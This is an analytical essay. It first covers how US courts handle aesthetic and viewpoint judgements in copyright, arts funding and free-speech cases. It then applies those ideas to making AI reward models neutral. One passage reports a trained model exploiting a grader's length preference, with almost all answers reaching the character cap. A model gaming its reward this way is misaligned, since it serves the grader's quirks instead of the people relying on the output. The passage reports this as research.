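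Arts funders have to rank applicants because they don't have enough money for all of them. The law governing the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal grant-making agency, sets "artistic excellence and artistic merit" as the criteria. A council of private citizens known for their knowledge of the arts reviews the applications. Another federal programme, which commissions art for government buildings, includes both local representatives and arts professionals on its selection committees. Congress makes the largest choices itself. In 2012, it gave the endowment $146 million and military bands $388 million. Congress also told the endowment to consider decency, and the Supreme Court upheld that condition in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998).

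Judges sometimes apply their own taste even when the statute does not require it. New York exempts admission to choreographed performances from sales tax, and Nite Moves, a club near Albany known for nude pole dancing, claimed the exemption. In 2012, the state's highest court rejected the claim by four votes to three, reasoning that the legislature had meant to promote "cultural and artistic performances". A dissenting judge replied that the statute did not distinguish between highbrow and lowbrow dance. Holmes would probably have agreed with the dissent, since he had protected a poster of ballet girls that other judges thought unworthy of legal protection.

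### Borrowing the artists' own standards

Walker and Depoorter (2015), in *Unavoidable Aesthetic Judgments in Copyright Law*, accept that judges cannot avoid aesthetic questions but object that they answer them inconsistently. They propose that judges take the viewpoint of a hypothetical "Community of Practice" that can place a work in its artistic context. If the composers of a piece of twelve-tone music believed that only the notes mattered, for example, a judge would compare only the notes. This approach is attractive because judges would not hold artists to the standards of a tradition those artists had rejected, and would assess a Dadaist's collage from the viewpoint of people who understood why it was ugly.

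Soucek replies that this proposal also takes a side. Even a judge who compares only the notes has looked outside the music to learn that this was right, which strict formalists think is never necessary. The two works in a copyright dispute may also come from communities with different standards, such as documentary photographers and artists who copy photographs to make a point about copying. Choosing which community to follow could then decide the case. Members of the same community may also disagree, as the experts on peeling paint did.

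A more practical danger is that the people who speak for a community are usually its established members. In the 1990s, the owner of a gay bar in Omaha asked the Nebraska courts to declare that three photographs of homoerotic drawings were not obscene. The director of a university art gallery testified that one could judge a work's artistic value by its form, or by where it had appeared and whether the artistic community respected the artist. The director found no serious artistic value in the pictures on either test, and the courts agreed. Soucek worries that relying on art institutions in this way gives less protection to artists who are outsiders or belong to marginalised groups, since they are among the least likely to have exhibited in a respected gallery.

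### Which judgements courts refuse

Judges refuse, at least officially, to make an artist's copyright depend on whether they like the work. They will decide what kind of thing a work is, what it means, whether its maker copied it and whether other people admire it. They will also rule on a work's worth when legislation makes a legal outcome depend on it. Even then, they usually ask only whether the work meets some minimum, and they often attribute the answer to experts or to a reasonable person.

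Some scholars think that even this refusal is a mistake. Cambridge University Press' *What Is Art* (2022) criticises courts for approving almost any design patent, a monopoly on a product's appearance, unless the design exactly copies an earlier one. It argues that avoiding judgements about creativity no longer makes sense, because people know far more about the creative process than they did in Holmes's time. That knowledge might help a judge tell whether a designer did anything creative, but it is less clear how it would help the judge decide whether the result was any good. Lavik and van Gompel's *On the Prospects of Raising the Originality Requirement in Copyright Law* (2013) points out that nobody had worked out how judges would assess merit if they stopped following Holmes, or whether they could separate good work from bad.

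Soucek thinks the usual defences of neutrality fail. Most judges know little about chemistry or economics, but they rule on patents and monopolies with the help of experts. Art would be different only if it had no standards for an expert to know, and hardly anyone believes that curators might as well choose paintings at random. An audience at a philosophy conference laughed when Soucek quoted a famous judge's remark that "in aesthetics there are no standards". The claim that all taste is relative is also itself a contested view about art.

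This is a good reply to the claim that judges are incompetent, but the comparison with chemistry is limited. Chemists can often run another test when they disagree about a compound, whereas two critics may agree about every brushstroke of a painting and still disagree about its worth. A judge who hears both critics learns what they disagree about but not who is right.

Soucek keeps one reason for neutrality, that the government should not impose an official taste. He thinks how much this matters depends on what happens to an artist whose work is judged unfavorably. Officials who choose a monument for a city park may follow any taste they like, because the city is speaking for itself. Officials who hand out grants or tax exemptions have nearly as much freedom, since a rejected artist can still make and show the work. Judging art is most dangerous in obscenity law, because an artist whose taste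 differs from the court's can go to prison. There, Soucek prefers Stevens's test to the majority's.

Copyright is hard to place on this scale. Refusing to protect the circus posters would have denied Courier a legal benefit but left it free to print them. A party that loses a fair use case, as the Warhol Foundation did, may face a court order to destroy the work. Giving one artist a right restricts what another may publish, so even a court that wants only to encourage art can suppress some of it.

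## What viewpoint neutrality means in American free speech law

Soucek's remaining reason for neutrality is that the government should not impose an official taste. American courts enforce a similar rule about opinions, called *viewpoint neutrality*. They read the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech against the government, to mean that officials may not favour or disfavour speech for the opinion it expresses. Congress can make a legal outcome depend on a work's quality, but almost never on its viewpoint.

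### Banning a subject and banning an opinion

Suppose a city bans all posters on lampposts. An inspector can enforce the ban without reading them. If it bans only political posters, the inspector has to read each one to know whether the ban covers it, and lawyers call such a rule *content-based*. If it bans only posters against the mayor, the rule is also *viewpoint-based*, because the mayor's supporters can still put up theirs.

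In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), a trademark case, the U.S. Supreme Court described viewpoint discrimination as an "egregious form of content discrimination" that targets "particular views taken by speakers on a subject". Courts normally presume that content-based rules are unconstitutional, whether or not they target a viewpoint. To overcome that presumption, the government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called *strict scrutiny*.

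The difference between the two poster bans matters most when the government opens its property or budget to speakers for a limited purpose. A town that provides a notice board for school events can refuse all political posters, but it can't refuse only those that oppose the mayor. In *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. National Endowment for the Arts*, a district court ruling on arts grants, Smith (2025) summarised the precedents as holding that some content restrictions may be lawful in such settings, but viewpoint discrimination never is.

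### Five cases on the line between them

*R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) arose after teenagers burned a cross in a Black family's yard. Prosecutors charged one of them under a city ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's courts had limited the ordinance to "fighting words", insults likely to provoke violence, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Supreme Court still struck it down. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the city could ban all fighting words but could not single out those on particular topics. He argued that the ordinance let people arguing for tolerance use fighting words against bigots but stopped the bigots from answering in kind.

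*Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995) extended the rule to funding. The university paid the printing bills of student papers but refused to pay for a Christian one, because its guidelines excluded work that promoted a belief about a deity or an "ultimate reality". Five justices held that this was viewpoint discrimination, since the paper discussed subjects that other papers covered, such as racism, from a religious perspective. The four dissenters replied that the guidelines excluded Jewish, Muslim and atheist work as well as Christian work, so the university had excluded a subject rather than a viewpoint.

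*Matal v. Tam* (2017) arose after the trademark office refused to register the name of an Asian-American rock band, the Slants, under a law against marks that disparage people. The government argued that the law was even-handed because it protected every group. All eight justices who took part ruled for the band, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that "giving offense is a viewpoint". Two years later, in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, the Court struck down a ban on "immoral or scandalous" marks, which the office had applied to the clothing brand FUCT. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the office had registered an anti-drug slogan but refused marks that made light of drugs.

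In *Vidal v. Elster*, by contrast, all nine justices upheld the trademark restriction. Steve Elster wanted to register the slogan "Trump too small", but trademark law forbids registering a living person's name without that person's consent. The law firm Finnegan notes that this was the Court's first ruling on a part of trademark law that was content-based but viewpoint-neutral. The justices disagreed about how courts should test such rules, as Ramsey (2024) explains in *Heightened Constitutional Scrutiny is Not Required for Content-Based Trademark Registration Laws*. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion relied on the long history of restricting names in trademarks.

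Elster objected that politicians are more likely to consent to praise than to mockery, so the rule would favour flattering marks. The Court answered that the office had also refused "I Stump for Trump". That refusal shows that the office applied the rule to both sides, but not that the rule affects them equally. A grader that penalised angry language in every political essay could have the same problem if one side of a debate had more to be angry about.

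### Decency, respect and the arts

Unlike the officials in these cases, the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) has to pick the best work. When Congress founded it in 1965, a Senate committee warned against undue preference for "any particular style or school of thought", noting that artists vilified in their own time had often become prophets to a later age. Holmes had made much the same point about Manet in *Bleistein*.

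Two exhibitions tested that commitment in 1989. One included homoerotic photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe, and the other showed Andres Serrano's photograph of a crucifix in urine. Both had received money from organisations that the NEA supported. Congress appointed an independent commission, which advised against banning particular viewpoints. In 1990, Congress kept excellence and merit as the criteria but told the NEA's chair to apply them "taking into consideration general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' diverse beliefs and values.

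Four performance artists, including Karen Finley, challenged the new clause after the agency had refused them grants, and two lower courts agreed with them. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the clause. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, read it as advisory: the NEA had to consider decency and respect, but it could still fund indecent or disrespectful art. The NEA said it complied simply by appointing people of varied backgrounds to its review panels.

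O'Connor distinguished the case from *Rosenberger*. The University of Virginia had offered to pay printing costs for student papers generally, while the NEA had to reject even some excellent projects. In a competition for artistic merit, she wrote, absolute neutrality was "inconceivable". But she warned that the Court would face "a different case" if the agency turned its subjective criteria into a penalty on disfavoured viewpoints. Finley had challenged the clause as written, so the Court did not decide whether the NEA could reject a particular artist for being disrespectful.

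Scalia, joined by Thomas, voted to uphold the clause but thought O'Connor had misread it. He argued that an official who must consider decency will favor the more decent of two otherwise equal projects, and that this is viewpoint discrimination. He thought it was constitutional anyway, because artists without grants are still free to shock the bourgeoisie and lose only the pleasure of "having the bourgeoisie taxed to pay for it" (quoted by Stuart Taylor Jr.). Justice David Souter, the only dissenter, agreed with Scalia that the clause discriminated by viewpoint, but thought this made it unconstitutional.

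Scalia and Souter's reading of the clause seems the more natural one. The clause has an effect only if considering respect sometimes changes a decision, and in that case irreverent artists lose some grants. In the law review article *NEA v. Finley*, Bloom called the ruling "a decision in search of a rationale". A rubric that gives one point out of ten for respecting the reader's beliefs can work like the clause. That point will rarely decide a comparison alone, but it counts against every blasphemous poem.

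### When a viewpoint becomes part of merit

*Finley* lets an agency select for quality but suggests that the agency cannot punish a viewpoint. Quality and viewpoint are hard to separate because a reviewer's judgement of quality depends partly on the reviewer's beliefs. A reviewer who rejects a play's message may sincerely find the play preachy, even though someone who shares the message may not notice any preaching. Officials can also define merit to include the opinions they favour, and a case now before a federal appeals court concerns an attempt to do so.

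In January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order barring the use of federal money to "promote gender ideology", which the order defines to include the idea that there is a vast spectrum of genders. The National Endowment for the Arts at first required applicants to agree to comply. After four arts organisations sued, the agency replaced that requirement with a new policy. Expert panels and the agency's council would review applications as before. The chair would then assess the artistic excellence and merit of the projects they recommended, "including whether the proposed project promotes gender ideology".

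The government admitted that promoting gender ideology could count against a project but never in its favour. Smith treated this as decisive. He reasoned that the policy was viewpoint-based because it penalised particular ideas about sex and gender, whereas restricting every project about those subjects would have been content-based. The government did not try to show that the policy could pass strict scrutiny, and gave no purpose for it beyond following the president's order. In September 2025, Smith set the policy aside and permanently barred the NEA from applying such a standard to the four organisations.

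The NEA appealed that November, according to a summary of the litigation, *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. National Endowment for the Arts* (Snyman and Brigstock, 2025). The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on October 7, 2026, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. *Judges press NEA on 'gender ideology' grant penalty* (Schrader, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer repeated the admission in court. The judges asked whether it mattered that the policy fell short of a ban. One of them said that taking five points off every Black applicant's score would be wrong even if some of those applicants still succeeded.

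If the NEA funded every project that scored at least 80, a five-point penalty would deny a grant to a play rated 83 but not to one rated 90. A penalty in a reward model can have a larger effect, because training amplifies it. Suppose a reward model takes 0.1 off the score of every poem with a certain message, and the weight β on the KL penalty is also 0.1. Under Rafailov and colleagues' formula, the fully trained model would write an otherwise equal poem without that message about 2.7 times as often as one with it.

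Other courts have ruled against the administration over grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled about 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, after officials used ChatGPT to find ones related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The cancelled projects included transcribing Greek and Latin texts and digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts. Judge Colleen McMahon held in May 2026 that the cancellations were viewpoint discrimination and permanently blocked them, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government argued that ChatGPT, not the agency, had done any discriminating. McMahon rejected this, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". By her reasoning, an agency that acts on a grader's scores is responsible for any viewpoint discrimination that results.

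In November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal in a similar dispute over cancelled research grants at the University of California. As the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026) reports, this left in place rulings that the cancellations had probably violated the First Amendment, and the lawsuit continues. The Court has therefore not yet decided the "different case" that O'Connor described in *Finley*.

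### Opinion or bad treatment?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned the harder problem of telling a viewpoint from a mistake. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a client's identity exploration or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, wanted to help clients reduce unwanted attractions if they asked. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment and affected speech only incidentally.

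The Court held, eight to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that she only spoke, and that calling her speech a treatment did not turn it into conduct. The Court reversed the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled for Colorado, and sent the case back for stricter scrutiny without finally deciding whether the law could survive.

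SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, reports that Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, called the case a "textbook" example of viewpoint discrimination. She asked readers to imagine the "mirror image" of Colorado's law, one that let counsellors discourage a gay or transgender identity but forbade them to affirm it. Anyone who would object to that law on free speech grounds should object to Colorado's too. But Kagan thought a more neutral law would raise a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

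Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the dissenter, warned that the ruling could weaken states' power to regulate medical care. A critical article on SCOTUSblog argues that the evidence shows this therapy is ineffective and harmful, and that a state should not have to wait for an injury before acting. The majority thought malpractice suits left more room for speech, because a patient who sues must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury.

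The essay claiming that the measles vaccine causes autism raises the same problem for a grader. It deserves a low score because its central claim is false, but its author would probably call that score viewpoint discrimination. To penalise an error, a grader needs evidence about the particular claim and can't just label one side of the debate substandard. It should also penalise equally bad errors on the other side.

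### Is there a neutral baseline?

Some critics think viewpoint neutrality is an illusion. In *There's No Such Thing as Free Speech* (1994), the literary scholar Stanley Fish argued that people who decide which speech to protect always rely on some view of what is good. The cases give this objection some support. The University of Virginia excluded a subject if one compares the Christian paper with an atheist paper, which the university would also have refused to fund, but it excluded a side if one compares the Christian paper with a secular paper on racism, which it would have funded. The justices split five to four on which comparison to make, and the definition of viewpoint discrimination does not settle the question.

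A rule that treats two sides equally can still favour one of them. Someone who believes that conversion therapy is abuse doesn't consider it a reasonable approach to counselling, so a rule that treats it as one of two reasonable approaches contradicts that belief. Restricting speech on a whole subject can also favour one side. If a city bans all posters about a housing shortage, the ban applies equally to landlords and tenants, but it helps anyone who wants the public to forget the shortage.

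These objections show that no rule is neutral between all possible views. The doctrine can still be useful, because judges often need to decide only whether officials would have treated the speaker differently for taking the other side. They don't need a theory of perfect neutrality to see that a ban on posters against the mayor fails this test, or that the NEA's one-way penalty does. Justices who disagree about much else agreed in *Tam* and almost agreed in *Chiles*. The test works less well when people can't agree on what the other side is, as in *Rosenberger*, and it doesn't catch a rule that suppresses a whole subject to help one side.

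### Who has to be neutral

The government does not have to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a religious group wanted to add a monument to a city park that already displayed the Ten Commandments. The Supreme Court let the city refuse, because permanent monuments in a public park express the city's own message. In *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022), by contrast, the city had let private groups raise their flags outside city hall but refused a Christian flag. Boston lost because it had played no meaningful part in choosing the flags or their messages, so the groups were speaking for themselves.

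Courts decide whose speech it is by considering the history of that kind of expression, who the public would think is speaking, and how far the government controls the message. The NEA's lawyers argued that its decision to fund a work was the government's own speech. Smith replied that the question was who spoke through the art. The agency did not edit the projects, and it had approved money for a theatre festival before the organisers had picked the plays. He also observed that the government can endorse a project "as good art" without endorsing its message. Similarly, a grader's judgement of a work's worth need not be a judgement of the position the work takes.

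The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not require private companies to be neutral, and it may even protect their choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's speech can itself be expression. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* quotes her opinion that a state may not interfere with such expression "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

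It is unclear how far the Supreme Court's NetChoice opinion protects AI graders. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the opinion as clearly protecting only curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines. Justice Barrett's concurrence asked whether any person has made an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful. One could ask the same about a reward model. A developer that writes a detailed rubric can more plausibly claim to express its own views than one that trains on strangers' votes and never learns which opinions they rewarded.

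A private developer may therefore choose whether to follow viewpoint neutrality, though the government can push for it in other ways, such as federal rules on which AI systems agencies buy. The developer would have to decide how much of the doctrine to copy. American courts treat racism as a viewpoint, so a grader that fully applied the doctrine could not mark down a skilful racist poem for its racism, only for faults that it would also penalise in a poem against racism.

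## What a neutral grader would have to do

A developer who wants to copy viewpoint neutrality has to turn it into something a program can compute. Take a user who asks for a short essay on whether a town should close its library, without saying which side to argue. The model in training writes several essays, some for keeping the library and some for closing it. Someone could reasonably call any of these five ways of scoring them neutral:

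- *Abstention*: the grader gives no verdict, so training neither encourages nor discourages any of the essays. In terms of scores, r(x, y) is the same number for every answer y to the request x.
- *Swap invariance*: when two works differ only in viewpoint, r(x, y_left) = r(x, y_right), where left and right stand for any two opposed sides.
- *Craft only*: the score depends on skill in execution and nothing else, so two works of equal craft score the same whatever they argue.
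- *Fidelity only*: the score depends only on whether the answer does what the request asked.
- *Neutrality of effect*: training leaves the mix of views or styles in the model's output as it was, or brings it to a proportion the developer has chosen. If π(v|x) is the share of answers that take view v, it must equal either the old share π_ref(v|x) or a target q_v, for every view.

To check neutrality of effect, a developer has to train a model and count what it writes. The other definitions concern the scores themselves, so the developer can check them before training.

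### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers have argued for decades about the same choice in government. John Rawls wanted *neutrality of aim*. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, quotes his requirement that institutions and policy are "not to be designed to favor any comprehensive doctrine", meaning a whole view of what is good and right. *Neutrality of effect* is stricter. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, defines it as forbidding any state action that makes a conception of the good life more likely to flourish or die out than it would otherwise be. According to Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect because he thought it impossible. Institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate, and he thought it "futile" to try to counteract this.

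Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, adds *neutrality of justification*, which a state violates when its fundamental reason for a policy is a judgement about the value of some way of life. Craft-only and fidelity-only graders can be neutral in both aim and justification, since their developers can defend every score without saying who is right about the library. But neither rule controls what the trained model writes. If the reference model writes better essays for keeping the library, training with a craft-only grader will make the model write more of them. Patten notes that liberals already accept such effects, since basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, and nobody thinks their followers deserve compensation. A rubric that rewards regular metre similarly makes free verse somewhat less common.

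Patten also thinks a neutral justification isn't enough. Suppose legislators have no idea whether the majority's religion is true but establish it anyway, because they expect this to make the state more respected. Their reason involves no judgement about the religion, yet most people would say the state had taken a side. A developer who rewarded majority opinions because they produce fewer complaints would be doing much the same thing.

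He proposes *neutrality of treatment*, under which policies must be equally accommodating to rival ways of life, whatever the results. His example is a public field that any group may book for any team sport. Softball players benefit far more than the town's few cricket lovers, who can't find enough people for a game, but the policy still treats both sports alike. Of the five rules, swap invariance is closest to this idea. It requires the same score for matched essays but doesn't constrain how many of each the model will write.

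Patten bases neutrality on a value that isn't itself neutral, a fair opportunity for people to pursue the lives they actually want. He concludes that the state need not be neutral toward outlooks hostile to other people's self-determination. A developer who followed him could probably depart from American free speech doctrine and mark down the skilful racist poem for its racism.

The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* says the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must reflect the deeper values behind the demand for neutrality. A developer that worries about shifting the opinions of millions of people should care about effects, while one that just wants to treat its users fairly might settle for equal treatment.

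### Abstention keeps the old mix

If every answer to a request gets the same score c, the training objective becomes c − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The divergence is never below zero, and it is zero only when the model in training matches the reference model, so the objective is highest when nothing changes. The exact solution gives the same result:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(c/β)

The factor exp(c/β) is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we divide by the total, and π equals π_ref. If the reference model writes essays in favor of keeping the library 80 percent of the time, the trained model will too.

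That 80 percent reflects the text the model learned from and anything the developer did to it before this stage. Christian and colleagues, for instance, traced the "Love" and "Freedom" leanings to the language models' probabilities before any reward training. A grader that abstains would leave those leanings in place.

*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) retells the philosopher Alan Montefiore's story of two children who each ask their father to take their side in a dispute. If he refuses to intervene, the older and stronger child will win, and the younger one may find this an odd sort of neutrality. The philosopher Joseph Raz took the story to show that acting neutrally can be unfair. A developer who abstains is arguably in a worse position than the father, because the developer chose the data that made one view more common, while the father didn't choose which child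 would be stronger.

One can still defend abstention as a way to avoid adding further influence, but it has to apply to every response to a request, whichever side the response supports. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a chatbot that refuses political requests from only one side becomes biased as a system. A grader that abstained only on essays for closing the library would have a similar problem.

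### Teaching a grader to call a tie

Even if a developer deletes contested comparisons from the training data, a reward model will still score contested work, because it gives a number to every answer, including answers unlike any that annotators compared. If the data contains no comparisons of library essays, for example, the model will score them using what it learned from other subjects. The developer can override those scores during training, or teach the reward model that some pairs are ties.

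The plain Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", a limitation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists first. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses an extended version for language models, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses one for video generators. In its usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + k · exp(r(B)))

Swapping A and B gives the chance that an annotator prefers B, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. k sets how common ties are, and at k = 1 there are none. *Reward Lightning* uses k = 5, so when two videos have equal scores, each has a one-in-six chance of winning and the chance of a tie is two in three. A gap of 1 between the scores lowers the chance of a tie to about 58 percent, so each tie label pulls the two scores together during training. *Reward Lightning* reports that a plain Bradley–Terry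 model often put sizeable gaps between tied videos, while the extended model kept those gaps near zero.

The tie label works if annotators use it for pairs they can't separate. Contested pairs are different, because each annotator may have a firm preference. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer one poem and 30 prefer the other, a developer who labels the pair a tie overrules all of them. That may be justified, since training can turn a 70 percent majority into near unanimity. But the label then records the developer's policy on taste, and someone has to decide which pairs that policy covers.

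### Dropping answers when judges disagree

Developers could instead have a grader abstain when its AI judges disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, drop-on-disagreement. The model in training writes eight answers to each question, and two AI judges rate every answer against the same rubric. If the ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the system replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers, so the answer has no effect on training.

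On medical questions, the best threshold for dropping an answer was a gap of 0.30 between the two judges' scores, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which removed about 5 percent of answers. A model trained on the average of the two judges scored 0.307 on a medical benchmark without dropping and 0.347 with it. The best model trained with a single judge scored 0.339. Liu and colleagues reached 0.364 with a different pair of judges by also giving more weight to the more confident judge.

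The method seems sensitive to the threshold for dropping answers. In a comparison on 1,000 of the medical questions, the model scored 0.314 when the system dropped no answers, 0.273 when it dropped 2 percent, 0.330 at 5 percent and 0.251 at 14 percent. It is hard to see why dropping 2 percent would hurt and 5 percent would help, so some of this may be chance variation between training runs. In science, the system dropped 24 percent of answers at the best threshold, and the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

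Liu and colleagues tested the method only on medicine and science, and it may well work less reliably on matters of taste.

Disagreement between AI judges is a poor sign that informed people disagree. These judges disagreed more about science, where most questions have right answers, than about medicine, so at least one was probably often wrong. Two judges can also share a taste that many readers lack, and then the filter discards nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter leaves shared biases in place and can discard an answer when one judge has correctly flagged a safety problem.

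Dropping an answer from training also doesn't stop it from becoming less likely. Suppose two judges mark eight poems. They give similar marks to seven of them, averaging 3, but one judge gives the eighth a 5 and the other gives it a 1. Training ignores the eighth poem and makes any poem that both judges gave a 4 more likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the eighth poem will tend to become less likely as a result.

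### When a small term decides

Few developers would want a grader to abstain on everything about an essay. A more tempting plan is to score taste equally and keep the criteria that look harmless. Suppose two poems get the same score for worth, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. The grader also slightly favours length, which adds 0.2 to the longer poem's score. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the longer poem after training are

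exp(0.2/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4 to 1

so the model writes it about 88 percent of the time. The score for worth cancels out, however large it is. If the grader had judged worth and put the shorter poem 0.2 ahead, the odds would have stayed even. Silence on worth hands the decision to whatever else the grader scores.

Length is a realistic example of a leftover preference. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with one of their AI judges, 97 percent of its answers reached a cap of 4,000 characters, compared with about 4 percent before training. With another judge, 43 percent of answers reached the cap, and a penalty on length reduced this to 0.2 percent without lowering the benchmark score. So developers can remove a leftover preference once they notice it. A preference for solemn poems, or for essays that end on a hopeful note, would be harder to notice and measure.

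Their training method also makes small terms matter, because it divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If four essays score 1.0 and four longer ones score 1.2, the average is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the long essays get +1 and the short ones −1. If the long essays had scored 3.0, the results would be the same. So when the other criteria tie, a slight preference for length gives the same initial push as a strong one.

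Fisher and colleagues cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and the formula gives the score difference that each degree allows. If a developer accepts odds of up to 1.1 to 1 between two matched essays, and β is 0.1, the essays' scores can differ by at most 0.1 · ln 1.1, or just under 0.01.

### Matched pairs, masks and rubrics

To train a reward model for swap invariance, the developer needs pairs of works that differ only in viewpoint. A writer or a language model can draft an essay that argues for keeping the library open, then rewrite it to argue for closing it, with the same structure, length and quality of evidence. Readers from both sides should check the result, because a supporter of the library may not notice that the opposing essay is weaker. The developer can then label the pairs as ties, or train with a penalty that grows with the gap between the two essays'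 scores.

Requests that specify a side need a different test. "Argue for closing the library" and "argue for keeping it" are different requests, and a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores are comparable only between responses to the same request. The developer can instead check that the score gap between a strong essay and a weak one is the same for both sides.

A masked comparison is meant to hide each work's viewpoint from the grader. For two essays about closing a library, a program might replace both "close the library" and "keep the library open" with "adopt the proposal" before an AI grader reads them. The grader may still guess each essay's side from its arguments, since only one is likely to mention pensioners losing a warm place to read. Masking works less well on a poem, because the words that reveal its position are often the words that make it good or bad.

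A grader can satisfy swap invariance and still train the model to dodge the question. It could score both essays low and give a high score to an answer that says only that the library opened in 1910 and has two floors. Rewarding essays that take a middle position doesn't solve this, because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, moderate views are political positions too. Iwasa makes a similar point with numbers. If one person wants −4 of something and another wants 6, then 1 is equally far from both, but choosing it favours a third person who wanted 1.

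Craft-only and fidelity-only graders are easier to build, at least in principle. The developer writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria and leaves out any about worth or position. Craft criteria might include whether a poem keeps to the metre it sets up, or whether each conclusion follows from what came before. Fidelity criteria come from the request.

The two rules can conflict. If a novelist asks for a clumsy love poem for a character to recite, a grader that scores only fidelity to the request will reward the clumsiness, while one that scores only craft will penalise it. If a user asks for "a beautiful poem", the fidelity-only grader must either judge beauty or ignore part of the request.

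### Measuring the effect

A grader is neutral in effect if training leaves the mix of views unchanged. Let p_v be the share of the reference model's essays that take view v, and let m_v be the average of exp(r/β) over those essays. Under the exact solution, the share of view v after training is proportional to p_v · m_v, so the mix stays the same only if m_v is the same for every view.

Equal average scores don't guarantee this. Suppose the reference model writes equally many essays for each side. Every essay for keeping the library scores 1.0, while half of those for closing it score 0.8 and half score 1.2, so both sides average 1.0. But with β at 0.1, the exponential weights the highest-scoring essays so heavily that m_v is about 3.8 times as large for closing the library, and essays for closing it grow from 50 to 79 percent of the output. This shift can happen even with a swap-invariant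 grader, because the reference model's essays for one side can vary more in quality.

The developer can correct the mix by adding a fixed amount to the score of every essay on one side. That breaks swap invariance, since two matched essays then get different scores because of the side they take. The developer also needs a program that sorts essays by view, and has to decide what the views are. An essay for moving the library into the town hall might count as supporting closing it, keeping it or neither.

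### Two harder pairs of essays

When two essays differ only in the side they take, all the rules that constrain the scores can require the same score for both. The rules conflict when the essays are less closely matched. In one harder pair, the essays are equally long and polished, but the one for closing the library relies on invented visitor figures. In another, the evidence is equally good, but 95 percent of residents want to keep the library and 5 percent want to close it.

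| Rule | One essay has invented figures | Views held by 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | No push against the invented figures | Keeps the reference model's mix |
| Swap invariance | Depends on whether "matched" covers evidence | Equal scores |
| Craft only | Equal scores, if the reasoning holds | Equal scores |
| Fidelity only | Equal scores, unless the request called for accuracy | Equal scores |
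| Neutrality of effect | May require extra reward for the side with worse evidence | Depends on the target mix |

For the invented figures, the simplest fix is to score factual correctness separately and apply neutrality only to what remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a similar principle from the philosopher Steven Wall, that a state should be neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can mislead people about how credible each view is, and that the quality of information may differ between political sides.

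Scoring correctness will change the mix of views if one side's essays contain more errors. A developer committed to neutrality of effect could compensate by adding a fixed amount to the score of every essay on that side. Accurate essays for closing the library would still score higher than inaccurate ones. But if all of the reference model's essays for closing it used invented figures, the added amount would cancel the penalty for inventing them.

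With residents split 95 to 5, it is unclear what mix of essays the grader should aim for. Raz argued, in Iwasa's account, that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Here the candidates include the reference model's existing mix, an equal split and the split among residents. If the reference model writes half its essays for each side, equal scores preserve that, and someone who read twenty of them might think the town was evenly divided. To match the residents, the grader would have to score essays for keeping the library about 0.29 (0.1 · ln 19) higher than equally good essays for closing it. A library supporter might call that an accurate picture of the town, but under swap invariance someone in the 5 percent would be right to call it a penalty for holding an unpopular opinion.

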